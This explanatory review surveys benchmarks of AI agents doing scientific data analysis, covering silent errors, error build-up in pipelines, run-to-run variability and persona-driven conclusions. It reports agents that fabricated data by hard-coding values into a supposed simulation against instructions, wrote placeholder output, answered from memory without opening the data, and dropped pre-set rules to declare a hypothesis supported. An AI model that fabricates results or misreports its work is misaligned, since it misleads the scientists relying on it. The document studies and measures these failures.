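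Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never worked backwards from such results to find the cause. For instance, they rarely tested part of a program on a case with a known answer. They usually accepted the output as valid, and in the worst cases they made up data.

One invented result came from a task on the quantum behaviour of a material. The agent wrote what looked like a complete simulation, but its main stage only repeated the preparatory stage. The plotting scripts took their data from simple decay curves whose values the agent had hard-coded, not from the simulation. The files had the required format, but several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

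The instructions had explicitly prohibited this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose track of early instructions during a long task, and then produce whatever fits the required format. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the agents' logs and didn't test it experimentally. They saw invented data in "several tasks", which is too vague to give a rate. *OSWorld-Science* reports four runs in which the agent delivered results from a substitute for the required simulation, so the behaviour isn't unique to PRBench.

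An agent that checks its work may still miss a mistake. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, agents submitted wrong finite element code that had passed their own checks.

### Silent errors in code written by people

Scientists made silent errors in their code long before language models could write it. In *scicode-lint*, Samsonau (2026) searched for such errors in the published code of papers that apply machine learning to other sciences. A small language model checked the code using 66 questions about common mistakes, such as letting test data influence a model's training. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged whether each finding was real.

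By this measure, 24 of 32 papers (75%) had at least one real problem. Samsonau had used these papers to improve the questions, so he also checked a separate set of 17 papers, and 12 of them (71%) had at least one. The papers date from 2025 or earlier, so people probably wrote most of the code, though some may have had help from AI.

These figures overstate how many papers had wrong results. Many of the problems made a program slow or hard to reproduce exactly, without making its conclusions false. In the larger set, only five of the 85 confirmed problems were in the most serious category, so they affected at most five of the 32 papers. But the search covered only 66 kinds of mistake, and would probably have missed, for example, a wrong sign in a physics formula.

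Samsonau also cites older work. In 1997, Hatton found that independent programs for the same algorithms, which should have agreed to six significant figures, sometimes agreed to only one. In 2015, Soergel estimated that a medium-sized bioinformatics analysis is practically certain to contain at least one error that changes its output.

Comparing Samsonau's 75% with the four mismatches in LQCDMaster's 70 tasks doesn't show that agents are more careful than people. A paper's code can contain many separate analyses, while each of Gao and colleagues' tasks was a single calculation with a known answer. A fair comparison would give scientists and agents the same tasks and check their results in the same way.

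## How errors build up in long pipelines

The more steps a workflow has, the more chances an agent has to get one wrong. In the simplest model, every step has the same probability *p* of being right, errors at different steps are unrelated, and a single error spoils the result. A workflow of *n* steps then gives the right result with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Steps | Each step right 95% of the time | Each step right 99% of the time |
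|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 95% to 99% makes little difference in a test of single steps, but it cuts the failure rate of a ten-step workflow from about 40% to 10%.

Real workflows break all of the model's assumptions. Errors often share a cause, for instance when an agent misreads the list of samples and gets every later comparison wrong. If one such cause accounted for all the errors, a ten-step workflow would be right throughout 95% of the time and wrong throughout the rest of the time.

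An agent can also correct its mistakes. Suppose it notices and repairs four out of five of them. A step that starts out right 95% of the time then ends up right 99% of the time (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99), and the ten-step workflow is right about 90% of the time. Correction helps much less with silent errors, because agents rely heavily on error messages to find their mistakes.

Some errors do little harm in later steps. If a faulty step doubles every read count, a gene with 100 reads in the untreated samples and 200 in the treated ones now has 200 and 400, so it still looks twice as active after treatment.

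These effects all make the simple model too pessimistic. But the model is too optimistic when an early mistake makes later steps harder, for example when an agent spends hours on a badly formatted file and then runs out of time.

Researchers often blame accumulated errors when agents fail at long analyses. *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists error accumulation among the causes of failure, and Koch and colleagues suggest it may explain low scores on BixBench3. In both BixBench3 and OmicsBench, the results depend on one another, so their scores can be compared with the model.

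### Scores at each depth

In August 2026 Koch and colleagues gave 13 models the raw data and methods of 20 published studies and compared 138 artifacts with the published versions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced on average 48% of a study's artifacts. The researchers also recorded each artifact's depth, which is the number of analyses needed to produce it from the raw data. The last column of the table gives the simple model's prediction if every analysis succeeded as often as those at depth 1.

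| Depth | Typical artifact | Number of artifacts | Pass rate, all models | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Table of gene counts | 56 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Table of genes whose activity changed | 44 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 3 or more | Biological processes those genes share | 38 | 0.24 | 0.03 or less |

The pass rate rises at depth 2 before it falls. If later steps could not correct errors, an artifact at depth 2 could pass only when the artifact it came from was correct. The higher rate would then have to mean that the depth-2 artifacts came mostly from easier studies. That may be part of the explanation, since the mix of depths may differ between studies.

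Depth is also a poor measure of the number of steps. To produce a table of gene counts, an agent has to check, trim and align the reads before counting them, which involves the largest files. Producing a table of changed genes from those counts may take only one more program. Grading the two tables can also catch different errors. Doubled counts would fail at depth 1, where the grading program compares the counts themselves, but the table of changed genes made from them might pass.

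The abstract combines depths 1 and 2 into one figure of 0.36 and compares it with the 0.24 at greater depth, which hides the rise between them. The online summary by Koch and colleagues describes a general decline and leaves out the figure for depth 2. The evidence for a decline after depth 2 is better, since six of the 13 models did significantly worse at depth 3 or more. But those analyses may be harder for reasons other than their depth. An enrichment analysis, for example, can give a different answer with a different version of its database.

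OmicsBench provides a second test. Shaked and Nagisetty gave agents its 662 subtasks one at a time, keeping each task's subtasks in one continuous session. All 14 combinations of model and agent software scored 0.06 to 0.12 lower on the second subtask than on the first, and later scores nearly always stayed below the first. All 14 also did worse on subtasks that built on earlier answers than on those that didn't.

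This fits the idea of accumulating errors better than the BixBench3 results do, but an error in one subtask doesn't always affect the subtasks that depend on it. In one published task, the agent studies a rare type of cell in the human kidney. It must first list the 15 genes whose activity rises most in these cells and the 15 whose activity falls most. The next subtask formally depends on that list, but the agent only has to say whether each of four genes named in the prompt rises or falls. An agent with a completely wrong list can still get this right. In another subtask, the agent looks for biological programs among all the genes that changed, so a mistake in the first analysis could carry over.

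The later subtasks may also just be harder. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving agents correct results for the earlier steps and measuring how much their later answers improve, but neither study did this.

OmicsBench gives clearer evidence that error rates differ between workflows. Average scores ranged from 0.24 on the hardest task to 0.94 on the easiest, while an agent usually scored about the same on all three runs of a task. So a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will do on a particular analysis.

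### Large datasets and unfinished runs

An average BixBench3 attempt took 6.8 hours, cost $43 and ran for 695 turns. In each turn, the model could issue commands and read the results. If one bad turn ruined an attempt, an agent that was right on 99% of turns would get through all 695 without a mistake in about one of every thousand attempts. The agents must therefore have recovered from most of their mistakes.

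Many of the worst attempts were ones in which the agent didn't recover. Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read a condensed record of each attempt and tag its failures from a list of ten types. Six of them were noticeably more or less common in the lowest-scoring quarter of attempts than in attempts overall:

| Failure | What the agent did | In the lowest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive retry loop | Kept trying much the same failing command | 2.2 times as common |
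| Premature termination | Stopped before writing every required file | 2.0 times as common |
| Environment setup failure | Could not get the necessary tools or reference data to work | More common |
| Incomplete data | Analysed fewer samples, conditions or genes than the prompt specified | More common |
| Synthetic or placeholder output | Wrote made-up or empty values | More common |
| Method misconfigured | Used the right method with the wrong parameters, comparisons or filters | Less common |

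The remaining types are misread inputs, unauthorised changes of method, wrong output formats and wasted time. Among the 65 highest-scoring attempts, only one ended prematurely and none got stuck in a retry loop.

Misconfigured methods were probably rarer in the worst attempts because an agent has to get fairly far into the pipeline before it can misconfigure anything. As models get better at finishing analyses, wrong settings in the completed ones, which are often silent errors, will probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

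The tags are imperfect evidence. GPT-5.5 was given each attempt's scores while tagging it, which may have biased it toward finding faults in low-scoring attempts. It was also one of the 13 models being tested. The very strong correlation (−0.92) between a model's number of tags and its average score is therefore less convincing than it appears.

Models averaged only 0.10 on studies with more than 100 GB of raw data, compared with 0.37 on those with less than 50 GB and 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 GB. The sudden drop suggests that the agents ran into a limit. Each had 24 hours, 128 GB of memory and a 500 GB disk. The largest dataset was 241 GB, and the agents had to copy any input file they wanted to decompress or change. Alignment also produces large intermediate files. An agent that didn't plan its use of disk space and processors could run out of room or time without making any scientific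 mistake.

Koch and colleagues suggest that large datasets leave more time for early errors to accumulate. A shortage of time or disk space explains the sudden drop at least as well, although the researchers chose only studies they judged feasible within the limits. There were only 20 studies, so the largest may also have been difficult for other reasons, such as their field. The models did badly on neuroscience and cell biology and well on microbiology.

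Spending more didn't reliably raise scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview cost $129 per study and scored 0.25, while Kimi K3 cost $15 and scored 0.47. A stuck agent can use a lot of tokens.

Newer models have improved the best score only slightly. On the leaderboard that Koch and colleagues maintain, Gemini 4 Argon took the lead in October 2026 with 0.523, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 0.515, Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.502 and GPT-6 Astra with 0.492. With so few studies, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. The drop in cost is clearer. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.470 at about $13 per study, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.480 at $34.

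### Agents' own selection rules

Most agents in OmicsBench delivered an answer, but it often contained the wrong set of results. Shaked and Nagisetty sampled 150 subtasks, had Claude Opus 5 describe each failed attempt, and used a clustering program to group similar descriptions. They found 12 recurring failures, which together cover 42% of the failed attempts, and sorted them into five families. The shares below leave out Grok 4.3, which behaved differently from the other models.

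| Family of failures | Share of grouped attempts |
|---|---|
| Submitted more than the subtask asked for | 37–55% |
| Replaced the subtask's criterion with the agent's own | 22–34% |
| Used a different procedure | 10–16% |
| Relied on prior knowledge instead of the data | 3–15% |
| Submitted less than the subtask asked for | 4–12% |

Some agents returned the same number of top genes for every group of cells, when the subtask required only the few genes that distinguish each group. Others added their own cut-offs to a subtask with a single criterion, and so lost genes that belonged in the answer. Some listed plausible genes and tested only those, so they could not find any they hadn't already thought of. Grok 4.3 wrote the answer from memory or from earlier turns, without opening the data, in half of its grouped attempts.

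A selection rule in the middle of a workflow can affect everything after it. One recurring failure was using p-values that hadn't been corrected for the number of tests. If a program tests 20,000 genes, none of which has changed, about 1,000 will look significant by chance at an uncorrected cut-off of 0.05. An enrichment analysis will then search for something these genes have in common, and the workflow will continue normally with whatever it finds.

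Some of these choices may be defensible. Claude Opus 5 could see the answer key when it judged the attempts, and subtasks that require a short list don't always specify how short it should be. But the kidney task's first prompt specified which genes to test and which thresholds to use, so an agent that replaced those rules would have failed to follow instructions.

OmicsBench may also slightly understate the agents' ability. The researchers set aside two groups of failed attempts, 379 in total, because a tool outage caused them. Based on the reported percentages, these are probably 8% to 10% of the failed attempts in the sample.

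When agents could retry answers that scored below 0.7, mean scores rose from 0.43–0.57 to 0.54–0.67. These averages include a lot of partial credit. On subtasks that were not purely multiple choice, only 15% to 24% of answers reached 0.7 on the first attempt, and 22% to 34% reached it within three attempts.

Guessing may account for some of this gain. On a question with four options, an agent that knows nothing has a 25% chance of being right the first time and a 75% chance within three attempts. Of the 662 subtasks, 177 offered only fixed choices. On the others, an agent can, for example, loosen a threshold until its gene list passes. An agent whose answers vary at random will also do better with three attempts than with one. Shaked and Nagisetty propose comparing these gains with those from retries without feedback.

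Nobody has an answer key for a new dataset, but a scientist can explain what looks wrong. In OmicsBench, the agent learned from the standard message only that its score was too low.

### Complete pipelines built on bad inputs

Fa and colleagues report much higher scores on BioAgent Bench, a set of ten common analyses. Claude Opus 4.5 completed every step when it ran in OpenAI's Codex, 96% of steps in Anthropic's Claude Code, and 93% in OpenCode. Gemini 3 Pro completed 97% in Codex but only 68% in OpenCode, so some failures blamed on a model may come from the software around it.

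An agent can complete the steps without getting the right answer, so the researchers also tampered with the inputs to see whether it would notice. These tests appear to have used GPT-5.2, which had completed 92.5% of the steps with normal inputs. The researchers ran each task only once under each condition. The agent noticed corrupted files in seven of the ten tasks. In two of the ten, it used a decoy file it should have ignored.

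The agent didn't always stop when it noticed the corruption. In three of the seven tasks it flagged the problem but tried to work around it, for example by downloading other reference data. In a fourth it carried on until a program failed. In the single-cell analysis it identified the problem and stopped, which was what the researchers wanted.

When the agent missed the problem, it could produce a wrong answer without any warning. One task was to find the mutation that causes cystic fibrosis in three siblings. The researchers scrambled the accompanying information so that it contradicted the prompt, but the agent continued and got a wrong result. In one of the decoy failures, it collected every file whose name had a certain ending, including the genome of an organism that didn't belong in the comparison. In the other, it chose a database of viruses for a study of bacteria.

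Later steps can't make up for such mistakes, however well they run. Fa and colleagues add that a person in the field would often have seen at once that the corrupted data were untrustworthy.

When between 800 and 1,900 words of unnecessary background was added to each prompt, completion fell by 28 percentage points on average. Three tasks went from full completion to zero because the agent kept restating the task and then gave up, while another task improved by 75 points. With one run each, some of these swings were probably chance, but pasting a long introduction to the field into a request is probably still a bad idea.

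Fa and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 repeat nine of the tasks four times with normal inputs. They compared the results using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. If two runs each return 100 genes and 60 are the same, the index is 60/140, or 0.43.

The published mean was also 0.43, but the figures for the nine tasks average 0.48. The mean comes to 0.43 only if the tenth task, which ran once, counts as zero. When runs reported numbers for the same items, the mean correlation between them was 0.73.

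Agreement varied enormously between tasks:

| Task | Jaccard index | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Count RNA transcripts in simulated data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Find the cystic fibrosis mutation | 1.00 | – |
| Find genes that differ between two growth conditions of a yeast | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Identify viruses in a dolphin sample | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Compare two bacterial communities | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Compare three mouse models of Alzheimer's disease | 0.16 | 0.22 |
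| Analyse single muscle cells before and after exercise | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Find gene clusters shared by four bacteria | 0.00 | – |
| Find mutations in evolved *E. coli* | 0.00 | – |

In the transcript task, the runs used different optional settings but their results still agreed, so not every difference between runs affects the result. The *E. coli* runs had practically no mutations in common, but some of that may be due to how the mutations were labeled. For instance, if the agent assembled the ancestor's genome from its reads, the same mutation could have a different position in each run. The agent has more to decide in the muscle-cell task. It has to group the cells, name the types and then compare genes within each type, so a different grouping changes every later comparison.

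### Why scores differ so much between tests

Agents have also done well on short problems with definite answers. *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* (Nair, Gunsalus and colleagues, 2026) introduced CompBioBench, a set of 100 tasks written by experts. The tasks use synthetic data, or real data with the labels removed or scrambled, so that each has one right answer. The agents started with hardly any software and had to fetch what they needed. GPT-5.4 in Codex got 83% right overall and 59% on the hardest questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82% and 49%, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 81% and 69%.

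BioMysteryBench uses a similar method. Anthropic, which created the benchmark, removed information such as a sample's origin and had models recover it from the data, as the testing company Vals AI explains. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* reports that current models performed on par with human experts and solved many problems that a panel of experts could not.

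| Test | Time per task | Data | What earns points | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompBioBench | 11–18 minutes on average | Varied, some synthetic | One right answer | 83% |
| BioAgent Bench | Under 4 hours | Small enough for 48 GB of memory | Completed steps | 100% |
| OmicsBench | Up to 3.6 hours on average | Up to 8.4 GB | An answer for each subtask | 57% without feedback |
| BixBench3 | 6.8 hours on average | 7–241 GB | Agreement with each published artifact | 52% |

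Weaker models can't explain the low scores. GPT-5.4 got 83% on CompBioBench, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol got 48% on BixBench3.

The simple model matches the size of the gap, but probably only by coincidence. Suppose a study is a chain of five artifacts, each with an 80% chance (about the success rate on CompBioBench) of being right if the one before it is right. If one wrong artifact makes all later ones wrong, the chances of getting each artifact right are 80%, 64%, 51%, 41% and 33%. The average is 54%, very close to the best score on BixBench3. But in this chain the first artifact is usually right, whereas most of BixBench3's depth-1 artifacts failed.

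Task length in hours also matters less than expected. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* introduced scBench-Long, in which agents must reach a study's conclusions from raw or nearly raw data. Koch and colleagues put the time per task at 4 to 65 minutes, but the best agents in LatchBio's study passed only 16 of 63 runs (25%). A newsletter, The Aggregate Digest, later listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 42.5%. These tasks overlap in length with those of CompBioBench but seem to leave more scientific decisions to the agent.

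However, agents can work for many hours and still do well. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a test that gave agents up to 12 hours to improve scientific programs, then scored the results with hidden tests. GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7 also beat the experts on some tasks. The programs already worked at the start, so an agent could compare each change with a version that ran. In BixBench3, an agent has only the raw data and a description of the method, so it can't compare its first table with a correct one.

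Data size probably explains part of BixBench3's low average but not OmicsBench's. OmicsBench's largest dataset is about the size of BixBench3's smallest, and agents still scored at most 0.57 without feedback.

BioAgent Bench's scores are high largely because of how it grades. GPT-5.2 completed more than 90% of the steps, but its repeated runs often produced different results, which can't all match the same reference exactly. Under BixBench3's grading, scores would probably have been much lower than the 90% to 100% completion rates that BioAgent Bench reported. CompBioBench also grades results, but only the final answer, so an agent isn't penalized for a flawed intermediate file that doesn't affect that answer.

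Dividing a study into short requests does not guarantee the success rates seen in short tests. OmicsBench divides its studies this way, and its agents still got a large part of the work wrong. However, in its test without feedback, nobody corrected an answer before the agent built on it. A scientist who checked each table before requesting the next step could stop some errors from spreading, but only those they recognised.

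## Why the same request gives different results

When Fa and colleagues repeated BioAgent Bench tasks with the same agent, the results had an average overlap of only 0.43 between runs. Variation like this has two sources. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can write a different program each time. Most requests also leave scientific choices open, such as which genes to filter out, so several programs can be reasonable answers.

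Randomness in the model's output does little harm if the request specifies every choice, because the programs then do the same calculation even if their code is worded differently. If the request leaves a choice open, that choice can vary at random each time the model writes the workflow. Once written, a workflow normally gives the same output every time it runs.

Some models let users reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model picks the most likely next piece of text, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. Answers can still differ at zero, because tiny rounding differences on the provider's servers can change which piece is most likely.

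### Three choices, eight workflows

Suppose a biologist asks an agent whether a drug changes the activity of Gene A, and the request leaves three choices open:

- Filtering: the workflow can test all 20,000 genes, or first drop the 8,000 with very few reads.
- Normalisation, which makes samples with different total numbers of reads comparable: there are two common methods.
- Statistical model: the workflow can compare treated and untreated samples directly, or also adjust for the donors' ages.

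Three choices with two options each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 workflows. Each workflow tests thousands of genes, so it has to correct its p-values. A common correction multiplies each gene's p-value by the number of genes tested, then divides by the gene's rank, counting from the lowest p-value. The full method also includes a final adjustment, omitted here. In this made-up example, Gene A ranks 100th in every workflow, and "yes" means a corrected p-value below 0.05.

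| Normalisation | Adjusts for age? | Uncorrected p-value | All 20,000 genes | 12,000 genes after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | No | 0.0002 | 0.040: yes | 0.024: yes |
| Method 1 | Yes | 0.0004 | 0.080: no | 0.048: yes |
| Method 2 | No | 0.0003 | 0.060: no | 0.036: yes |
| Method 2 | Yes | 0.0006 | 0.120: no | 0.072: no |

Four of the eight workflows show a significant effect of the drug on Gene A, and four don't. No single choice determines the answer, and a user who asks once sees only one of the eight results. The disagreement is smaller than this split suggests, because corrected p-values of 0.048 and 0.060 are almost equally strong evidence but fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

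Real pipelines differ in similar ways. *A comparative study of RNA-Seq and microarray data analysis* ran four pipelines on data from the same lymphoma cell line. Three found 287, 340 and 375 significantly changed genes, and the fourth found 20. On samples from rectal cancer patients, the fourth pipeline found the most, so it isn't simply stricter than the others. *Variability in estimated gene expression among commonly used RNA-seq pipelines* (Arora, Pattwell and colleagues, 2020) compared five pipelines on 6,690 human samples. The five gave similar estimates of activity for nearly 88% of protein-coding genes, but their estimates for the rest differed more than fourfold.

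Much of the disagreement concerns weak or rare signals. In *Sensitivity, specificity, and reproducibility of RNA-Seq differential expression calls*, different methods typically agreed on no more than 64% of the changed genes. Agreement rose to 86–91% after the researchers removed genes with small changes or low activity.

### One prompt, many attempts

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a task that a manager might give a junior analyst. Each model had to write code that combined 12 yearly files of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, identified reappointments, calculated a reappointment rate for each organisation and year, and tested whether the rate was related to the number of appointments. Each model made ten attempts at every combination of two prompt styles and four temperatures, for 480 attempts in all.

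Identical requests sometimes gave different results, even at temperature zero. The estimates formed clusters, which suggests that the models took a few distinct approaches. These approaches differed mostly in how they prepared the data. For example, an appointment counted as a reappointment if the same person had already held the same post, so the classification depended on the order of the records, and programs ordered tied records differently. Programs also differed in how they treated records with no organisation, and some left out whole files.

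The estimated relationship varied in size and direction, but the conclusion varied much less. Like the human analyst, most attempts found no significant relationship, and only a few could have led a reader to the opposite conclusion. The study covers one task, and the models couldn't run their code and revise it.

Agents can revise their work, but their behavior also varies between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents used their tools in much the same order each time (a similarity of 0.87 out of 1) but varied more in the details they filled in (0.69). *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave agents the same simulated financial data three times. All three runs reached the same yes-or-no conclusion in 70% to 85% of cases with the models Opus, Sol and Terra, but in only 15% to 45% with the small model Qwen3-32B.

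### How the model and the persona change the answer

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three questions. One question, from a well-known study of human analysts, was whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The other two concerned AI's effect on programmers' speed and the link between television news and political views. The researchers specified exactly which quantity to estimate, so the results couldn't differ because the analyses measured different things.

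The study also used five personas, which are parts of the agents' prompts that describe the analyst's attitude. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as made-up results.

| Persona | Attitude in the prompt | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Neutral | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
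| Confirmation seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation seeking | Maximise the support by any means | 57% |

The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the negative and the strong confirmation-seeking personas, depending on the question. The difference between the negative and positive personas was modest. Asking an agent to find support therefore matters much more than telling it what to expect. The choice of model also changed the answers, especially on the soccer and programming questions.

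The audit reduced these differences but didn't eliminate them. On the television question, even the analyses that passed differed on the direction of the effect. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models tested. It rejected 18% of its own model's runs and between 26% and 48% of each other model's runs. Its own runs may have been better, or it may have judged them more leniently.

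Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw a reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, and the undocumented details didn't change the conclusion. At least in this case, randomness had little effect once the main choices were settled.

### Opposite conclusions that pass review

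Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that belief alone had a larger effect. They chose four disputed questions: the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas and ran 20 agents with each, producing 160 reports. They instructed every agent to analyse the data rigorously and never requested a particular result.

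Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its final result. Agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results at first, but their results moved apart over the rounds. On immigration, for instance, agents with the pro-immigration persona more often based their analyses on new arrivals, which tended to give positive effects. Analyses based on the total number of immigrants tended to give negative ones. Agents also tended to choose a final result that fitted their persona, which widened the gap further.

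In an earlier study of the same immigration data, estimates from human teams with opposing views differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points. They still differed by 0.8 points after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removes any real relationship. The agents' analytic choices must have produced this remaining gap.

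An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), with no significant difference between opposing personas. People with doctoral-level training in statistics also checked 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers per analysis. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40, including analyses from both sides of each question. But the reviewers agreed only weakly with one another, with an AC1 of 0.30 (an agreement score on the same scale as Cohen's kappa).

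The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses. A reviewer that passed every analysis would have matched it on 31, so this is poor evidence that the AI reviewer can identify analyses that experts would reject. Reviewers often found no serious fault in either side's analyses, but some of those analyses may still have been unsound. The reviewers also saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, much as readers of a paper do, and not the 99 the agent had set aside.

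Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration question as Miao and colleagues but got a different result. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with newer models. Giving the agents a prior view against immigration changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. The findings may differ because Miao and colleagues compared only the single result that each agent had picked from 100, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared all the estimates.

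However, explicitly telling Claude Code to look for supporting results raised the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly dropped the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Researchers can guard against this by setting the rule before they see any results, for example by requiring four of six estimates to be significant and in the predicted direction.

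### Selective reporting

A person can exploit this variation without changing the prompt. If an agent's runs were spread evenly over the eight workflows in the Gene A example, each run would have a 50% chance of giving a "yes". Three runs would include at least one "yes" 87.5% of the time, and at least one "no" equally often. Miao and colleagues report that 100 analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could therefore get it in an afternoon and publish only that run, with valid code and a reasonable explanation.

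The m-value is a proposed measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. Of 4,392 collected immigration analyses that had passed AI review, 71% gave a negative effect. The m-value of a reported result is twice the share of these analyses with results at least as high, or at least as low, whichever share is smaller. If 1.5% are at least as low, the m-value is 0.03. A p-value, by contrast, covers only the uncertainty from the data within one chosen analysis.

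Of the human teams' reported analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had made typical choices. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with selective reporting. The excess could also arise because people prefer different methods from agents, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had tried. An m-value depends on which analyses the agents happen to produce, so a low one justifies a closer look but doesn't prove misconduct.

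### Error or honest uncertainty

Whether variation is an error depends on why the results differ. If the laboratory used a "reverse" kit, a run that sets the strand to "forward" is wrong. If two runs differ because only one adjusts for age, both may be reasonable, and reporting only one would make the result look more certain than it is.

Sometimes the question is ambiguous. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents measure yearly trends in the trading volume of a stock-market fund. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be true if the price of a share rises. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents, so specifying dollars or shares would have removed most of it.

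Human analysts disagree for the same reasons. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* cites a re-analysis that found four interpretations of the human soccer study's research question. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) compared the 29 human reports from that study with 100 runs of Codex, scoring each conclusion from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). On this scale, 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents' concluded "yes". The human scores were more evenly spread, while the agents' formed two clusters, around 70 and 40. The soccer study is famous, so the agents may have known its published answer. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents recalled it instead of analysing the data.

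Counting "yes" answers can also exaggerate disagreement. In the human immigration study, 25% of estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive and the rest were not significant. But *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele, 2023) points out that 90% of the standardised estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037, so most teams had found an effect close to zero.

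Readers can't judge a choice that the report doesn't mention. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) extracted the decisions from the code of 204 agent analyses and 19 human ones of the soccer data. The written reports revealed about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the humans'. The choice that most influenced the agents' verdicts was how to calculate standard errors, which a reader might mistake for a technicality.

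Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar gap when their agents tried to reproduce a published immigration study. With the original code, both agents matched every number they could. Without it, they usually got the direction and significance right but rarely the exact numbers. The original researchers didn't report, for example, how they had handled the code 999,996, which meant "no answer" in an income column. This and three other unstated choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people.

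### What repeated runs can show

Running a request several times is an easy way to discover that a conclusion is fragile. Cui and Alexander recommend repeating it with models from at least two providers. In tests by Rewolinski and colleagues, five runs were enough to classify most datasets, but the three most ambiguous needed far more. Asking the agent how sure it is works much less well. Its estimate of how often a repeat would give a stronger "yes" had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual frequency.

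Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, because a model may strongly prefer certain choices. Suppose that for each of the three choices in the Gene A example, an agent takes the option that favours a "yes" 90% of the time. Any two of these options are enough for a "yes", so 97% of its runs will give that answer (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972). The result looks almost certain, even though half of the defensible workflows give a "no".

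Gao and Xiao found that, to measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet chose one kind of measure and every agent running Claude Opus chose another. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the method that 58% of human teams had chosen in a similar study, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this choice. Agents that see one another's work can also come to agree without good reason. After reading five highly rated reports, many agents switched to the methods in those reports, apparently by imitation.

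Repeated runs can also give the same wrong answer. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a table of gene statistics and asked them to select genes by stated rules, ten times for each request. When asked for the top 20 borderline genes, each model gave the same list every time. Gemini 3's list was right, but GPT-5.2's had an overlap of only 0.14 with the correct one, and Claude Opus 4.5's had none. In another task, Claude listed 20 genes per run that weren't in the table. Claude may have failed so completely on a simple task because of a problem with how it received the table, but a user couldn't have detected this from ten identical answers.

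Majority voting doesn't help when most runs make the same error. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested agents on general-knowledge questions and found that voting among three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left about 40% of the questions unanswered. The agents were consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of questions.

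Using several different models helps, but less than using the same number of independent models would. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models that graded answers. The ten models are equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders, by the standard formula 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the models a scientist would most want to use are also less independent.

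Rewolinski and colleagues also test agents on data with a known answer. They shuffle each column of the dataset separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns, and run the agent many times on both the real and the shuffled data. If the two sets of answers look alike, the agent's conclusion that a relationship exists doesn't come from the data. Agents sometimes reported a strong relationship in shuffled data, either because they misread a significance test or because they tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

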